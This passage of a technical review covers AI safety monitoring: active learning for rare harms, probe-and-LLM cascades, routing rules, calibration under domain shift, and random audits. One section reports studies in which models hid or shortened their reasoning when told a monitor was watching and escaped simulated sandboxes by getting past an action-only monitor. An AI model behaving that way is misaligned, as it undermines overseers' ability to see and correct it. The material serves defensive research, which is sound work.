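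Uncertainty sampling still did worse than random choice when the 50 starting examples came from all the religious groups, with an F1 of 0.05 against 0.13. It did find hateful comments. From the skewed start it selected 69, while random choice would find about ten. One possible reason for its poor performance is that it also selected many harmless comments that look hateful, and training on these led the classifier to flag very little.

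Discriminative active learning ignores the harm score. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the unlabelled comments that look least like those already labelled. Of the 101 hateful comments it found, 94 targeted groups missing from the starting set. On the news task, it found 83 relevant articles, while uncertainty sampling found 219. Covering the pool also relies on differences between examples instead of harm scores, but it recovered no more of the missing groups than random choice did. Silcock and Löwe could not explain why.

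No rule produced a usable monitor on the hate-speech task. Fewer than one in five flags were correct, and even with the best rule, the monitor missed almost half of the hateful comments. These figures depend on the threshold for flagging a comment, and the first stage of a cascade would use a lower threshold to catch more hateful comments. The test set had only 110 hateful comments, though averaging over 25 runs makes the large differences between rules more reliable.

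Other evidence on rare classes is limited. Silcock and Löwe cite 2020 work by Mussmann and colleagues in which uncertainty sampling far outperformed a fixed data-collection method on text-pair matching tasks with extremely few positives. Most comparisons with modern language models used classes that made up at least 5–10% of the data. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) reached 86.44% accuracy on toxic comments with only 145 labels from GPT, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a rare class.

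A safety team has the same difficulty as the keyword searcher. It doesn't know which kinds of harm its starting examples leave out, so it can't search for them. Labelling only uncertain requests is therefore risky. A safer plan is to reserve some labels for requests unlike any labelled before, and to test the monitor's recall separately on each kind of harm the team knows about.

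## Experiments on cascades of cheap and expensive monitors

Cascades are older than language models. In 2001, Viola and Jones published a face detector that scanned many small windows of each picture, nearly all of which contained no face. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they showed that a first layer using little computation could quickly reject the vast majority of these windows and leave the heavy computation for the ambiguous ones. In *Language Model Cascades* (2024), Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues study the same arrangement for text, in which a small model answers first and a deferral rule decides whether to call a large one. If the models cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per request and the rule defers a share $D$ of requests, the average cost per request is $c_1+Dc_2$.

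Their main difficulty was length bias. Scoring answers by their total probability made the cascade defer long answers, and scoring them by the average per token made it defer short ones. Using the probability of a single token, such as the least probable one, often worked better, but the best choice varied between tasks, so they trained a rule that combines several such scores. A harm monitor that outputs a single number avoids this problem. In harm monitoring, $c_1$ matters more because the first stage runs on every request and most requests are harmless.

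### Reusing the deployed model's computation

A separate language model used as a monitor has to process every conversation again. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) estimates that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to inference costs.

A harm probe avoids the second pass because it reads hidden states that the deployed model computes anyway. It works like the probes for a model's own errors, except that its training labels mark harmful content.

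In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computation a probe saves when monitoring Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers each. Their preferred probe needs about 16,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many, and one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion. These figures exclude the computation that produces the activations. Excluding it is reasonable only if whoever runs the monitor also runs the model.

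A probe scores each token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage. If three consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.003. Cunningham and colleagues instead used the highest value of a moving average that weights the newest score and the previous average equally. In the same example, the moving average rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. In their tests on prompts about biological weapons, the plain average did worse than the smallest language model they tried, while the moving-average method at least matched a separate classifier 2% the size of the deployed model. McKenzie and colleagues preferred an attention probe, which learns a second set of weights for how much each token should count.

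Newer probes score text while the model is still writing it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trained one on a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of difficult harmless task records. On new records of a model working through multi-step tasks, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks. Many earlier probes learned from a single label for a whole turn or conversation, which makes it hard to tell whether they distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply to it.

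### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe to find "high-stakes" conversations, in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This category includes ordinary requests for medical or investment advice, so it is much broader than misuse.

GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages in matched pairs. In one pair, a resident of a fishing town asks how to gather evidence of illegal waste dumping, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. The messages were matched to keep the probe from relying on length or tone. Word choice was harder to control, and even after filtering, a classifier that only counted words correctly classified 88.9% of the training data. A similar word-based classifier did much worse than the probe on real conversations, which suggests that the probe had learned more than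 vocabulary.

The six test sets came from existing collections of harmful requests, tool use, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogues, mental-health posts and prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.929 for prompting the same model to judge the conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe did slightly better than prompting, at 0.887 against 0.877.

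The gap was wider at a strict threshold. With a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe had a recall of 43% and the best language-model monitor 55%. If 100 of 10,000 messages were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and flag 99 others, so about 30% of its flags would be right. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

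They suggest that a first-stage probe could run at a false positive rate of 20–40%, where its recall is much higher. But the second monitor would then read 20–40% of the harmless traffic, which reduces its workload by a factor of only 2.5 to 5. The millionfold saving in compute applies to the probe by itself, and the compute a cascade uses depends almost entirely on how much traffic it escalates.

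The probe made some crude errors on hand-written examples. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the experimenters removed the word "emergency". A request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people scored lower than such instructions normally would, because the harmless part diluted the harmful part.

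A few labelled examples from the deployment setting can correct some of these errors. Four of the six collections had a separate development set, and McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probe on samples from those sets, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved the probe's average AUROC, and with enough examples it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The synthetic messages still helped when 256 real examples were available. The language-model monitors did not get the same extra training, so we can't tell from this experiment which kind of monitor benefits more. If high-stakes messages are rare in the traffic, finding enough of them may also require labelling far more than 32 messages.

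### Choosing the cases nearest the median

In McKenzie and colleagues' cascade, the probe scores a batch of conversations and sends a fixed percentage of them, those with scores closest to the batch's median, to a language model. The cascade uses the median because the probe is not calibrated, and it underestimated the stakes on most of the test sets. If conversations that score 0.3 are high-stakes half the time, the probe is least reliable at 0.3, and a rule that escalates conversations scoring near 0.5 would pick the wrong cases. Finding the least reliable score directly would require labels, while finding the median requires only recent scores.

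The median is a good substitute on these test sets because half of the conversations in each are high-stakes. If a probe ranks them well, the shift from mostly low-stakes to mostly high-stakes conversations falls around the middle of the ranking. Live traffic lacks this balance. If 100 of 10,000 messages are high-stakes, escalating the 20% nearest the median selects those ranked between about 4,000 and 6,000. A probe with an AUROC of 0.916 places an average high-stakes message above about 92% of the low-stakes ones, so most high-stakes messages would rank far above this band and would not be escalated to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues advise against routing this way in deployment, where a high-stakes verdict would be a reason for further checks.

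The cascade averages the probe's and the language model's scores for escalated cases and keeps the probe's score for the rest. Averaging was more consistent than taking the higher score or replacing the probe's score with the language model's. A cascade that ran a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama on 40% of cases performed as well as that model run on all of them. More generally, cascades matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. No cascade beat the strongest monitor, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

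Part of this gain comes from averaging rather than choosing the right cases. Adding a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe still improved the results, because the two made different mistakes. But adding a prompted model of about the same size made the cascade much worse.

### Filtering out the harmless cases

Cunningham and colleagues tested a design closer to the face detector. The first stage treats every prompt that scores below a threshold as harmless, and the strongest classifier decides the rest. This suits traffic with few harmful prompts, because the threshold can be set far below most harmful prompts' scores without sending much to the second stage.

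Besides probes, they tried retraining a copy of the deployed model's final layer to output a harm verdict. This reuses all the earlier layers and performed about as well as a separate classifier that adds 25% to the computation. The real computation figures are confidential, so for illustration they assumed that the moving-average probe uses 0.1% of the strongest classifier's computation and the retrained layer uses 4.25%. If 5% of harmless prompts reach the second stage, the whole cascade uses 5.1% with the probe and 9.25% with the retrained layer. In the experiments, both first stages cut computation more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance.

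At some thresholds, the cascade did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even without averaging, probably again because the stages make different mistakes. Some harmless prompts that would have fooled the strong classifier scored very low in the first stage and never reached that classifier. The risk is that harmful prompts can be filtered out the same way. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful prompts and the second catches 90% of those it receives, the cascade's recall is 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a first stage with three verdicts (harmless, harmful and unsure) that passes on only the unsure cases. This would save calls to the second stage on obvious harms, but the second stage would still not receive the harms that the first labels harmless. Google has since developed probes for Gemini, and Anthropic has developed a two-stage cascade for Claude, described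 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

### Predicting whether the second monitor would help

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that the best rule escalates where the large model has the greatest advantage, which may not be where the small one is least sure. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, measured the difference on 250 school maths problems, using Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters. Their accuracy figures imply the following split:

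| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 28.4% | 8.8% |
| Small model wrong | 20.0% | 42.8% |

The large model also fails on about two-thirds of the problems the small model gets wrong, so even a perfect detector of the small model's errors would waste that share of calls to the large model. Semantic entropy, computed from ten of the small model's answers, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but whether escalation would fix them with an AUROC of only 0.734. The small model was just as uncertain on problems that neither model could solve as on problems that only the large model could solve. Still, escalating the most uncertain 56% of problems gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for always using the large model, because the cascade kept some of the small model's correct answers to problems the large model would have got wrong.

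Pishehvar and colleagues describe a probe trained directly to predict whether escalation would help. Combined with semantic entropy, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.733 for semantic entropy alone. But the test set had only 26 arithmetic problems, and 0.895 was the best result from a search through several variants.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, ran a larger test of this idea on safety monitoring. They call the second monitor the expert and define the delegation value of a request $x$ with true label $y$ as

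$$v(x,y)=P_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x)-P_{\text{probe}}(y\mid x).$$

A positive value means the expert gives the true label a higher probability than the probe does, so replacing the probe's score with the expert's would help.

One example is a radiology report about a wrist, labelled low-stakes. The probe correctly scored it 0.051 and the expert scored it close to 1, so the delegation value is about −0.95. Median routing with a 20% budget escalated the report, because many of the probe's scores were low and 0.051 was close enough to the median to make it the 24th most uncertain of 128 cases. Averaging the two scores gives about 0.53, so the report is wrongly classified as high-stakes.

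The true label is unknown when a request arrives, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations to predict the delegation value. They used 1,380 labelled conversations that both the first probe and the expert had already scored. Training minimised squared error, so the ideal prediction for a group of similar requests is their average delegation value. The cascade escalates a request to the expert when the prediction exceeds a threshold, and the expert's score replaces the first probe's. Unlike McKenzie and colleagues' method, the cascade can decide about each request as it arrives, without waiting for a batch.

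#### What the value probe gained

The tests used four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets and a probe on Llama 3.2 1B. The strong expert was Gemma 3 27B. The weak expert was the same Llama model prompted to judge the text, and it was less accurate than the probe. When at most 35% of cases could go to the expert, value routing beat median routing by 4.0 AUROC points and 2.8 percentage points of accuracy with the strong expert. With the weak expert, the gains were 4.4 and 6.6 points.

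The two methods also combined the scores differently, since median routing averaged them. When Pona and colleagues made both methods average the scores, or both replace the probe's score, value routing kept its advantage at low and moderate budgets. It also did not use its whole budget when more calls did not help. With the weak expert and a limit of 80% of cases, value routing escalated about 35%, while median routing escalated the full 80% and was less accurate.

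With the strong expert and a 20% budget, the two methods spent their calls on different datasets:

| Test set | Average delegation value | Escalated by value | Escalated by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.24 | 31.8% | 11.4% |
| Doctor–patient dialogues | 0.14 | 31.5% | 11.3% |
| Clinical notes | 0.10 | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Tool use | 0.09 | 7.5% | 35.3% |

Median routing escalated tool-use conversations most often, although the expert added the least there. The value probe was not told which dataset a conversation came from, but it could learn to recognise the type of text, which seems to explain much of its advantage with the strong expert. Median routing escalated far fewer harmful requests than the value probe did, but those it escalated had a slightly higher average delegation value (0.485 against 0.470).

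The comparison also favours the value probe because it trained on labelled conversations from the same four sources as the test, while the harm probe, which supplied the uncertainty scores, trained only on synthetic messages. McKenzie and colleagues had already shown that real examples improve this kind of probe. Pona and colleagues do not report what happens if the harm probe also trains on the 1,380 labelled conversations, so some of the gain may come from the extra data rather than from predicting the expert's advantage.

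#### Guaranteeing a minimum accuracy

The same system can search for the threshold that uses the fewest expert calls while keeping accuracy above a set level. Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy, with at most a 10% chance of falling short. They used Learn-then-Test to certify thresholds and repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data. For comparison, they accepted any threshold whose observed error on the same calibration cases was at most 20%.

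| | With the statistical test | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that broke the accuracy requirement | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Trials that produced a usable threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average share of cases escalated | 45.2% | 20.8% |
| Average accuracy | 82.3% | 80.3% |

The last two rows cover only trials that produced a threshold. Among those trials, about 8.5% broke the requirement with the test and 44% without it.

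The test has to leave a margin for chance. Each trial had roughly 555 cases for certifying a threshold. With that many, the cascade must be right on slightly more than 82% of them to rule out a true accuracy below 80% with 90% confidence. Reaching that level took more than twice as many expert calls. No threshold passed in a third of trials, and an operator would then have needed more labels, a better expert or a lower requirement. A limit on the escalation rate is much easier to guarantee, because counting escalations takes no labels.

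### A cascade within a single probe

The second stage does not have to be another language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built a probe that computes more terms when the first ones leave it unsure. Its input $z$ is the average hidden state of the prompt, and the full score is

$$s(z)=b+w\cdot z+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k.$$

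The first two terms are a linear probe, which adds up evidence from each number in the hidden state separately. The squared terms can respond to pairs of numbers. For example, they can raise the score when a prompt mentions a toxic chemical and also asks about ventilation systems, even if neither is suspicious alone. The higher terms can respond to larger combinations.

Suppose the operator accepts a verdict when the probability of harm is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If the linear part gives $s=0.4$, the logistic function converts this to a probability of 0.60, so the probe computes the squared terms. If these add −1.9, the score falls to −1.5 and the probability to 0.18, so the probe returns "harmless" and skips the remaining terms.

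This works only if the shorter versions are good classifiers too. Oldfield and colleagues therefore trained the linear part first, froze it, then trained the squared terms to improve on it, and so on up to the fifth power. When they trained all the terms together, the shorter versions were unreliable.

They tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to deceive a monitor. On Gemma 3 27B, the cascade often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. But across four models, the full polynomial's F1 score was only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's, and adding terms sometimes made the results worse.

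Stopping early also saves little computation in absolute terms. Each extra power takes about 64 times as much computation as the linear part, so the full polynomial takes about 257 times as much. For Gemma 3 27B this is still only about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, while a separate 27B monitor needs about 55 billion operations for one token. An operator could therefore compute every term for every prompt with little added computation. The design is more useful for getting a stronger probe without running a second model than for saving computation. Oldfield and colleagues note that a language model could still be added as a final stage. That stage could bring in new information, which the later polynomial terms cannot do because all the terms are computed from the same vector.

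### Choosing between uncertainty and value

Uncertainty routing can start as soon as a probe is running, because it needs only the probe's scores. Value routing needs labelled requests that have been run through both monitors, and the operator has to refit the value probe whenever the expert changes. Refitting takes little work because the old labels remain valid. The operator only has to run the new expert on the stored requests (1,380 in Pona and colleagues' experiment), train another small probe and recalibrate the threshold. A new version of the deployed model is more disruptive because it changes the activations, so every probe needs retraining, whichever routing rule the operator uses.

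Getting the labels is harder, particularly for harmful requests on which the two monitors disagree. The extra work is most likely to be worthwhile when the expert is unreliable or good at only some kinds of request. An operator can check this by running the expert on a labelled sample from every range of probe scores. If the expert's advantage is largest where the probe is least sure, there is little reason to train a value probe.

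Delegation value also counts correcting a missed harm the same as correcting a false alarm, although in the earlier example the losses were 100 and 5. An operator could multiply each training target by the loss at stake, so that the value probe gives higher scores to requests where the expert might catch a serious harm. Pona and colleagues did not test this, and their balanced datasets would not have shown how well such a rule works when harmful cases are rare. Their accuracy guarantee has the same limitation, because the 80% target, though demanding on balanced data, is trivial to meet when harm is rare.

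The labels also raise doubts about both sets of experiments. GPT-4o rated each conversation from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues removed those rated between 4 and 7 or with low confidence. This makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes many of the borderline conversations that a deployed cascade would have to handle. If those conversations are ambiguous, like the lock question, escalating them would help less than the experiments suggest.

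GPT-4o's labels may also differ from an operator's judgement of what is high-stakes. When McKenzie and colleagues labelled 20 conversations from each test set by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. For the prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, these figures fell to 75% and 58%. By GPT-4o's label, the expert was badly wrong to call the wrist report high-stakes, but a hospital that uses a chatbot to interpret scans might also consider it high-stakes, and the delegation value would then be about +0.95 instead of −0.95.

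## Tests on unfamiliar inputs, long tasks and deliberate evasion

Shah and colleagues acknowledged in Google DeepMind's proposal that calibration has the least support on rare and unfamiliar inputs, where monitors matter most. If a monitor scores a new kind of attack at 0.001, no stronger monitor checks the request and nobody labels it, so the next version of the monitor is likely to make the same mistake. A critic can therefore argue that uncertainty estimates give false assurance about the most dangerous inputs while saving work on inputs that posed little danger.

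### Confidence on new domains

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods for classifiers under distribution shift. *CALIBER* (2026) cites their paper for the point that confidence estimates reliable on the training distribution may not stay reliable elsewhere. Its own method trains language models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. On two unfamiliar question sets, models trained this way on mathematics had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the strongest comparable baseline, but were still not well calibrated.

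*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests a medical pipeline that works much like a cascade. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answers a question, and if its confidence is low, the pipeline fetches five documents and the model answers again.

| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
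| US medical licensing exam | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| General health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| Specialist medicine | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

The documents helped most on the specialist questions, where the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On 200 of these questions, She and colleagues compared five signals, including token probabilities, agreement among five samples and stated confidence. The AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, and the samples tended to agree on a wrong answer. Using these signals to decide when to fetch documents gave an accuracy of 17.5% to 19.0%, compared with 19.4% for fetching at random and 27.0% for always fetching. She and colleagues recommend always fetching when the model's calibration in the domain is unknown.

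The specialist questions had ten options each, so an accuracy of 14.8% is close to guessing, and no confidence score can distinguish lucky guesses from wrong ones. Guessing doesn't explain the whole result, though, because five models with 229 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters got 30.5% to 57.5% of the specialist questions right, yet the AUROC of their stated confidence was only 0.41 to 0.61. Two of the five also had an AUROC near chance on the licensing exam, but those figures are imprecise because each model gave fewer than 20 wrong answers.

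Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small models to pick out the names of people, organisations and places in company filings. They set every threshold using filings, then tested the models on financial news and general tweets. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of the whole output was the best error signal on filings, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.63 on tweets. The probability of the name's own tokens had an AUROC of 0.80 on filings and 0.72 on tweets. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the whole-output signal fell further because most of the output is fixed formatting, which gets a probability near 1 on any input. An operator who chooses the signal that works best on familiar data may therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar data.

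Agreement among five samples looked well calibrated on all three sources, with an ECE of 0.10 to 0.12. But on news and tweets, accuracy dropped in the highest-confidence group instead of rising. A pipeline would never escalate those cases, and the ECE, which is an average, did not reveal the problem.

The benefit of deferring doubtful cases also depended on the size of the shift. When the Qwen model answered only the 40% of filing sentences it was most confident about, the share with an error fell from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, the share fell from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%, but only when the model answered few sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences had an error, and no signal isolated a clean subset large enough to be useful.

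Other recent results are mixed. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on familiar tasks, but the gains did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) transferred an answer-agreement method from one group of languages to another. The method's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities, even though its formal guarantee no longer applied.

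### Questions that have no answer

Some requests, like the lock question, lack information that anyone would need to judge them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models notice such gaps, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog's owner states the dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give, but leaves out the dog's weight. Larger Llama models abstained barely more often than small ones. Training two models to reason cut their abstention by 24% on average. Letting them reason for longer generally made them worse at abstaining, although it improved their accuracy on reasoning tasks.

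The reasoning models often wrote that they were unsure but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that such models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't state this in their answers. If monitors that reason have the same fault, an operator should check the reasoning or the hidden states for signs of uncertainty, as well as the final verdict. The models in both papers are now old, and developers can train models directly to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to output the phrase "I don't know", which a pipeline can detect by exact match.

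### How a guarantee fails when the mix of requests changes

A threshold can lose its guarantee even if the monitor handles every request as it did before. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the monitor passes 900,000. The monitor misses 1% of harmful requests in plain language and 40% of those in coded language. The operator chose the threshold so that the monitor misses at most 5% of all harmful requests.

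| | Plain harmful requests | Coded harmful requests | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the operator set the threshold | 900 | 100 | 9 + 40 = 49 | 4.9% |
| Three months later | 500 | 500 | 5 + 200 = 205 | 20.5% |

The miss rate has quadrupled, but the operator's usual statistics would hardly show it, because the 156 additional requests the monitor passes each day change the share of traffic it passes by less than 0.02 percentage points. An operator who knew the new proportions could calculate the new miss rate from the old labels, but not if the traffic included a third kind of harmful request that was missing from the calibration set.

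### Errors that build up over a long task

Agents raise a further problem, because a task may take hundreds of steps and one bad step can spoil it. Suppose a monitor gives each of ten steps a 90% chance of being right. Multiplying these gives $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, for the whole task. The product is correct if each score already assumes that the earlier steps were right, because then the chain rule of probability applies:

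$$P(\text{all right})=\prod_{i=1}^{K}P(\text{step } i \text{ right}\mid\text{earlier steps right}).$$

If the scores instead rate each step by itself, the product is correct only when errors are independent. Suppose all ten steps rely on one file, and the agent opened the wrong file with a probability of 10%. The steps are then all right or all wrong together, and the chance that all are right is 90%. At the other extreme, if errors never coincide, ten chances of 10% add up to certainty that one step is wrong. For step scores $c_1,\dots,c_K$, the general limits are

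$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-\sum_{i}(1-c_i)\Bigr)\;\le\;P(\text{all right})\;\le\;\min_i c_i.$$

So if each of ten steps scores 90%, the whole task's chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. When steps share causes of error, as in the file example, multiplying the scores makes the task look riskier than it is.

False alarms also accumulate over long tasks. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, a task with five sound steps has a 77% chance of finishing without a flag, and a task with a hundred has a 0.6% chance. For 95% of sound hundred-step tasks to finish without a flag, the monitor's false positive rate per step would have to be about 0.05%.

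#### Whether models notice their own mistakes

Some agent designs have the model state its confidence after each step and go back when the number drops. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested this on maths problems with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and its confidence that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions, located the first mistake in each of 2,017 flawed solutions.

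The models' stated confidence in the step containing the first mistake averaged between 95.3% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence detected that the solution had gone wrong with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56. The step number alone gave 0.69 to 0.74, because later steps are more likely to come after a mistake. The models' confidence in everything so far was nearly the same as their confidence in the latest step, so it did not accumulate uncertainty across steps.

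Theron then cut off solutions right after the first mistake, replaced both stated confidences with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. He did the same with correct solutions to measure the damage from a false alarm. The table shows the results when he also instructed the model in the prompt to re-examine its work if its confidence was below 50%.

| Model | Flawed solutions corrected, 95% tag | Flawed solutions corrected, 10% tag | Sound solutions still right, 95% tag | Sound solutions still right, 10% tag | Break-even precision |
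|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% | 21% |

All four models responded when someone else put doubt into their context, although they had seldom expressed doubt themselves. The last column gives the share of a separate monitor's flags that must be right for the warnings to do more good than harm. For Llama, a warning raises the success rate by 15.9 points on flawed solutions and lowers it by 22.8 points on sound ones, so the break-even point is $22.8/(15.9+22.8)$, or 59%. Phi-4's figure is the least certain, because its loss on sound solutions could be due to chance.

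These results are a good reason not to use an agent's stated confidence to decide when to escalate. The models may still have had a usable signal of error, since Theron did not test token probabilities or a separate checking pass. The models were also small and had no special training for long reasoning. Of the 2,017 flawed solutions, 231 still reached the right answer, so even a perfect detector of wrong steps would flag some tasks that end well.

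### Systems that act differently under a monitor

Attackers can manipulate an uncertainty score as well as a verdict. If an AI system changes its behaviour when it recognises a judge, calibration measured in tests may not hold in deployment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests for related changes before companies release new models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models solve harder problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can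 better control what their reasoning shows. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, they also succeeded more often than earlier models at getting past a monitor that saw only their actions.

The sandbox result shows what models can do when told to, but not how often they would try it unprompted. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), adds that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. It also reports that some models considered whether they were under evaluation, and that OpenAI's agents wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up, though it calls its measures imperfect proxies.

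Each new release of a model is a distribution shift for a monitor that reads its reasoning, even if users send the same requests as before. Scores calibrated on an older model that wrote out its plans may greatly understate the risk from a newer one that writes less. The operator has to recheck the scores with every release.

### What random audits can establish

An operator can answer the objection most directly by checking a random sample of the requests that the monitor passed. If a reliable check of $n$ requests finds nothing harmful, then with 95% confidence the harmful share of all passed requests is below the value $u$ for which $(1-u)^n=0.05$, which is about $3/n$. For a sample of 3,000 requests, this upper bound is 0.1%.

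In the earlier example, this bound is nearly worthless. A share of 0.1% of 900,000 passed requests is 900, and only 1,000 of the day's requests are harmful, so the monitor could be missing almost 90% of them. To show that it misses at most 5%, the operator has to show that no more than 50 of the 900,000 are harmful. The number of clean audits needed is about

$$n\approx\frac{3\times\text{requests passed}}{\text{tolerated miss rate}\times\text{harmful requests}}=\frac{3\times900{,}000}{0.05\times1{,}000}=54{,}000.$$

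At a minute each, these audits would take 900 hours. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the harmful requests they see, the operator needs 67,500 audits. Even a monitor that misses 2.5% of harmful requests would have only a 22% chance of a clean result, because the sample would contain 1.5 misses on average. The operator could spread the audits over a month at 1,800 a day, but the bound would then apply to the month's average, and the miss rate could be higher in some weeks.

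Audits are better at detecting a large rise in the miss rate than at confirming that the rate is low. If half of the harmful requests became coded, the expected number of misses in 54,000 audits would rise from about three to twelve. An operator can save reviewers' time by running the expensive monitor on the sample first and having them check only what it flags, but the audit then cannot find harms that both monitors miss.

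Planting known harmful requests in the traffic takes far less work than a random audit. If a monitor catches all of 59 such requests, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of requests like them. But the result applies only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant, and a random audit can turn up others.

### Novelty detectors, second monitors and fresh labels

Zheng and colleagues propose checking for severe shift first and using confidence thresholds only on inputs that pass this check. An experiment by She and colleagues gives this some support. They trained a classifier to distinguish licensing-exam questions from specialist ones. It detected the change of domain but could not predict which specialist questions the model would get wrong. Detecting the change is enough for a rule that escalates all the specialist questions. Similarly, Silcock and Löwe's rule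 of selecting comments unlike those already labelled found hate speech that uncertainty sampling had missed.

A novelty detector has two weaknesses in a safety pipeline. Most of the unfamiliar requests it flags are harmless, and flagging 5% of a million daily requests adds about 50,000 reviews a day. It also misses harmful requests that resemble ordinary traffic, and a careful attacker would try to make requests look ordinary.

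A second monitor can catch the first monitor's confident errors if it fails on different requests. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful requests, together they miss 1% when their errors are independent and 10% when they miss the same requests. An operator can estimate the overlap by running the second monitor on known misses of the first. However, the second monitor has to check the requests that the first confidently passed, which removes most of a cascade's savings unless the second monitor also takes little computation. A probe on the deployed model's activations works well alongside a small text classifier because it uses different evidence and adds almost no computation.

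Recalibrating on fresh labels can correct a threshold after the traffic has changed. In the example, the operator could lower the threshold until the monitor misses only 9% of coded requests. This would bring the overall miss rate back to 5%, but the monitor would escalate more requests. Recalibration works only if the scores still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. On She and colleagues' specialist questions, the scores did not rank answers at all, and none of the five corrections tested raised the AUROC by more than 0.001.

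The source of the fresh labels also matters, because a cascade produces labels mainly for the requests it escalates. An operator who recalibrates on those alone would see the 300 coded requests that the monitor stopped but none of the 200 it passed. Random audits of the passed requests can reveal these misses. With 54,000 audits among 900,000 passed requests, each miss that reviewers find represents about 17, so twelve misses suggest roughly 200 a day. Those requests will already have reached the chatbot before the operator can count the misses and move the threshold.

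## Reports from systems in use

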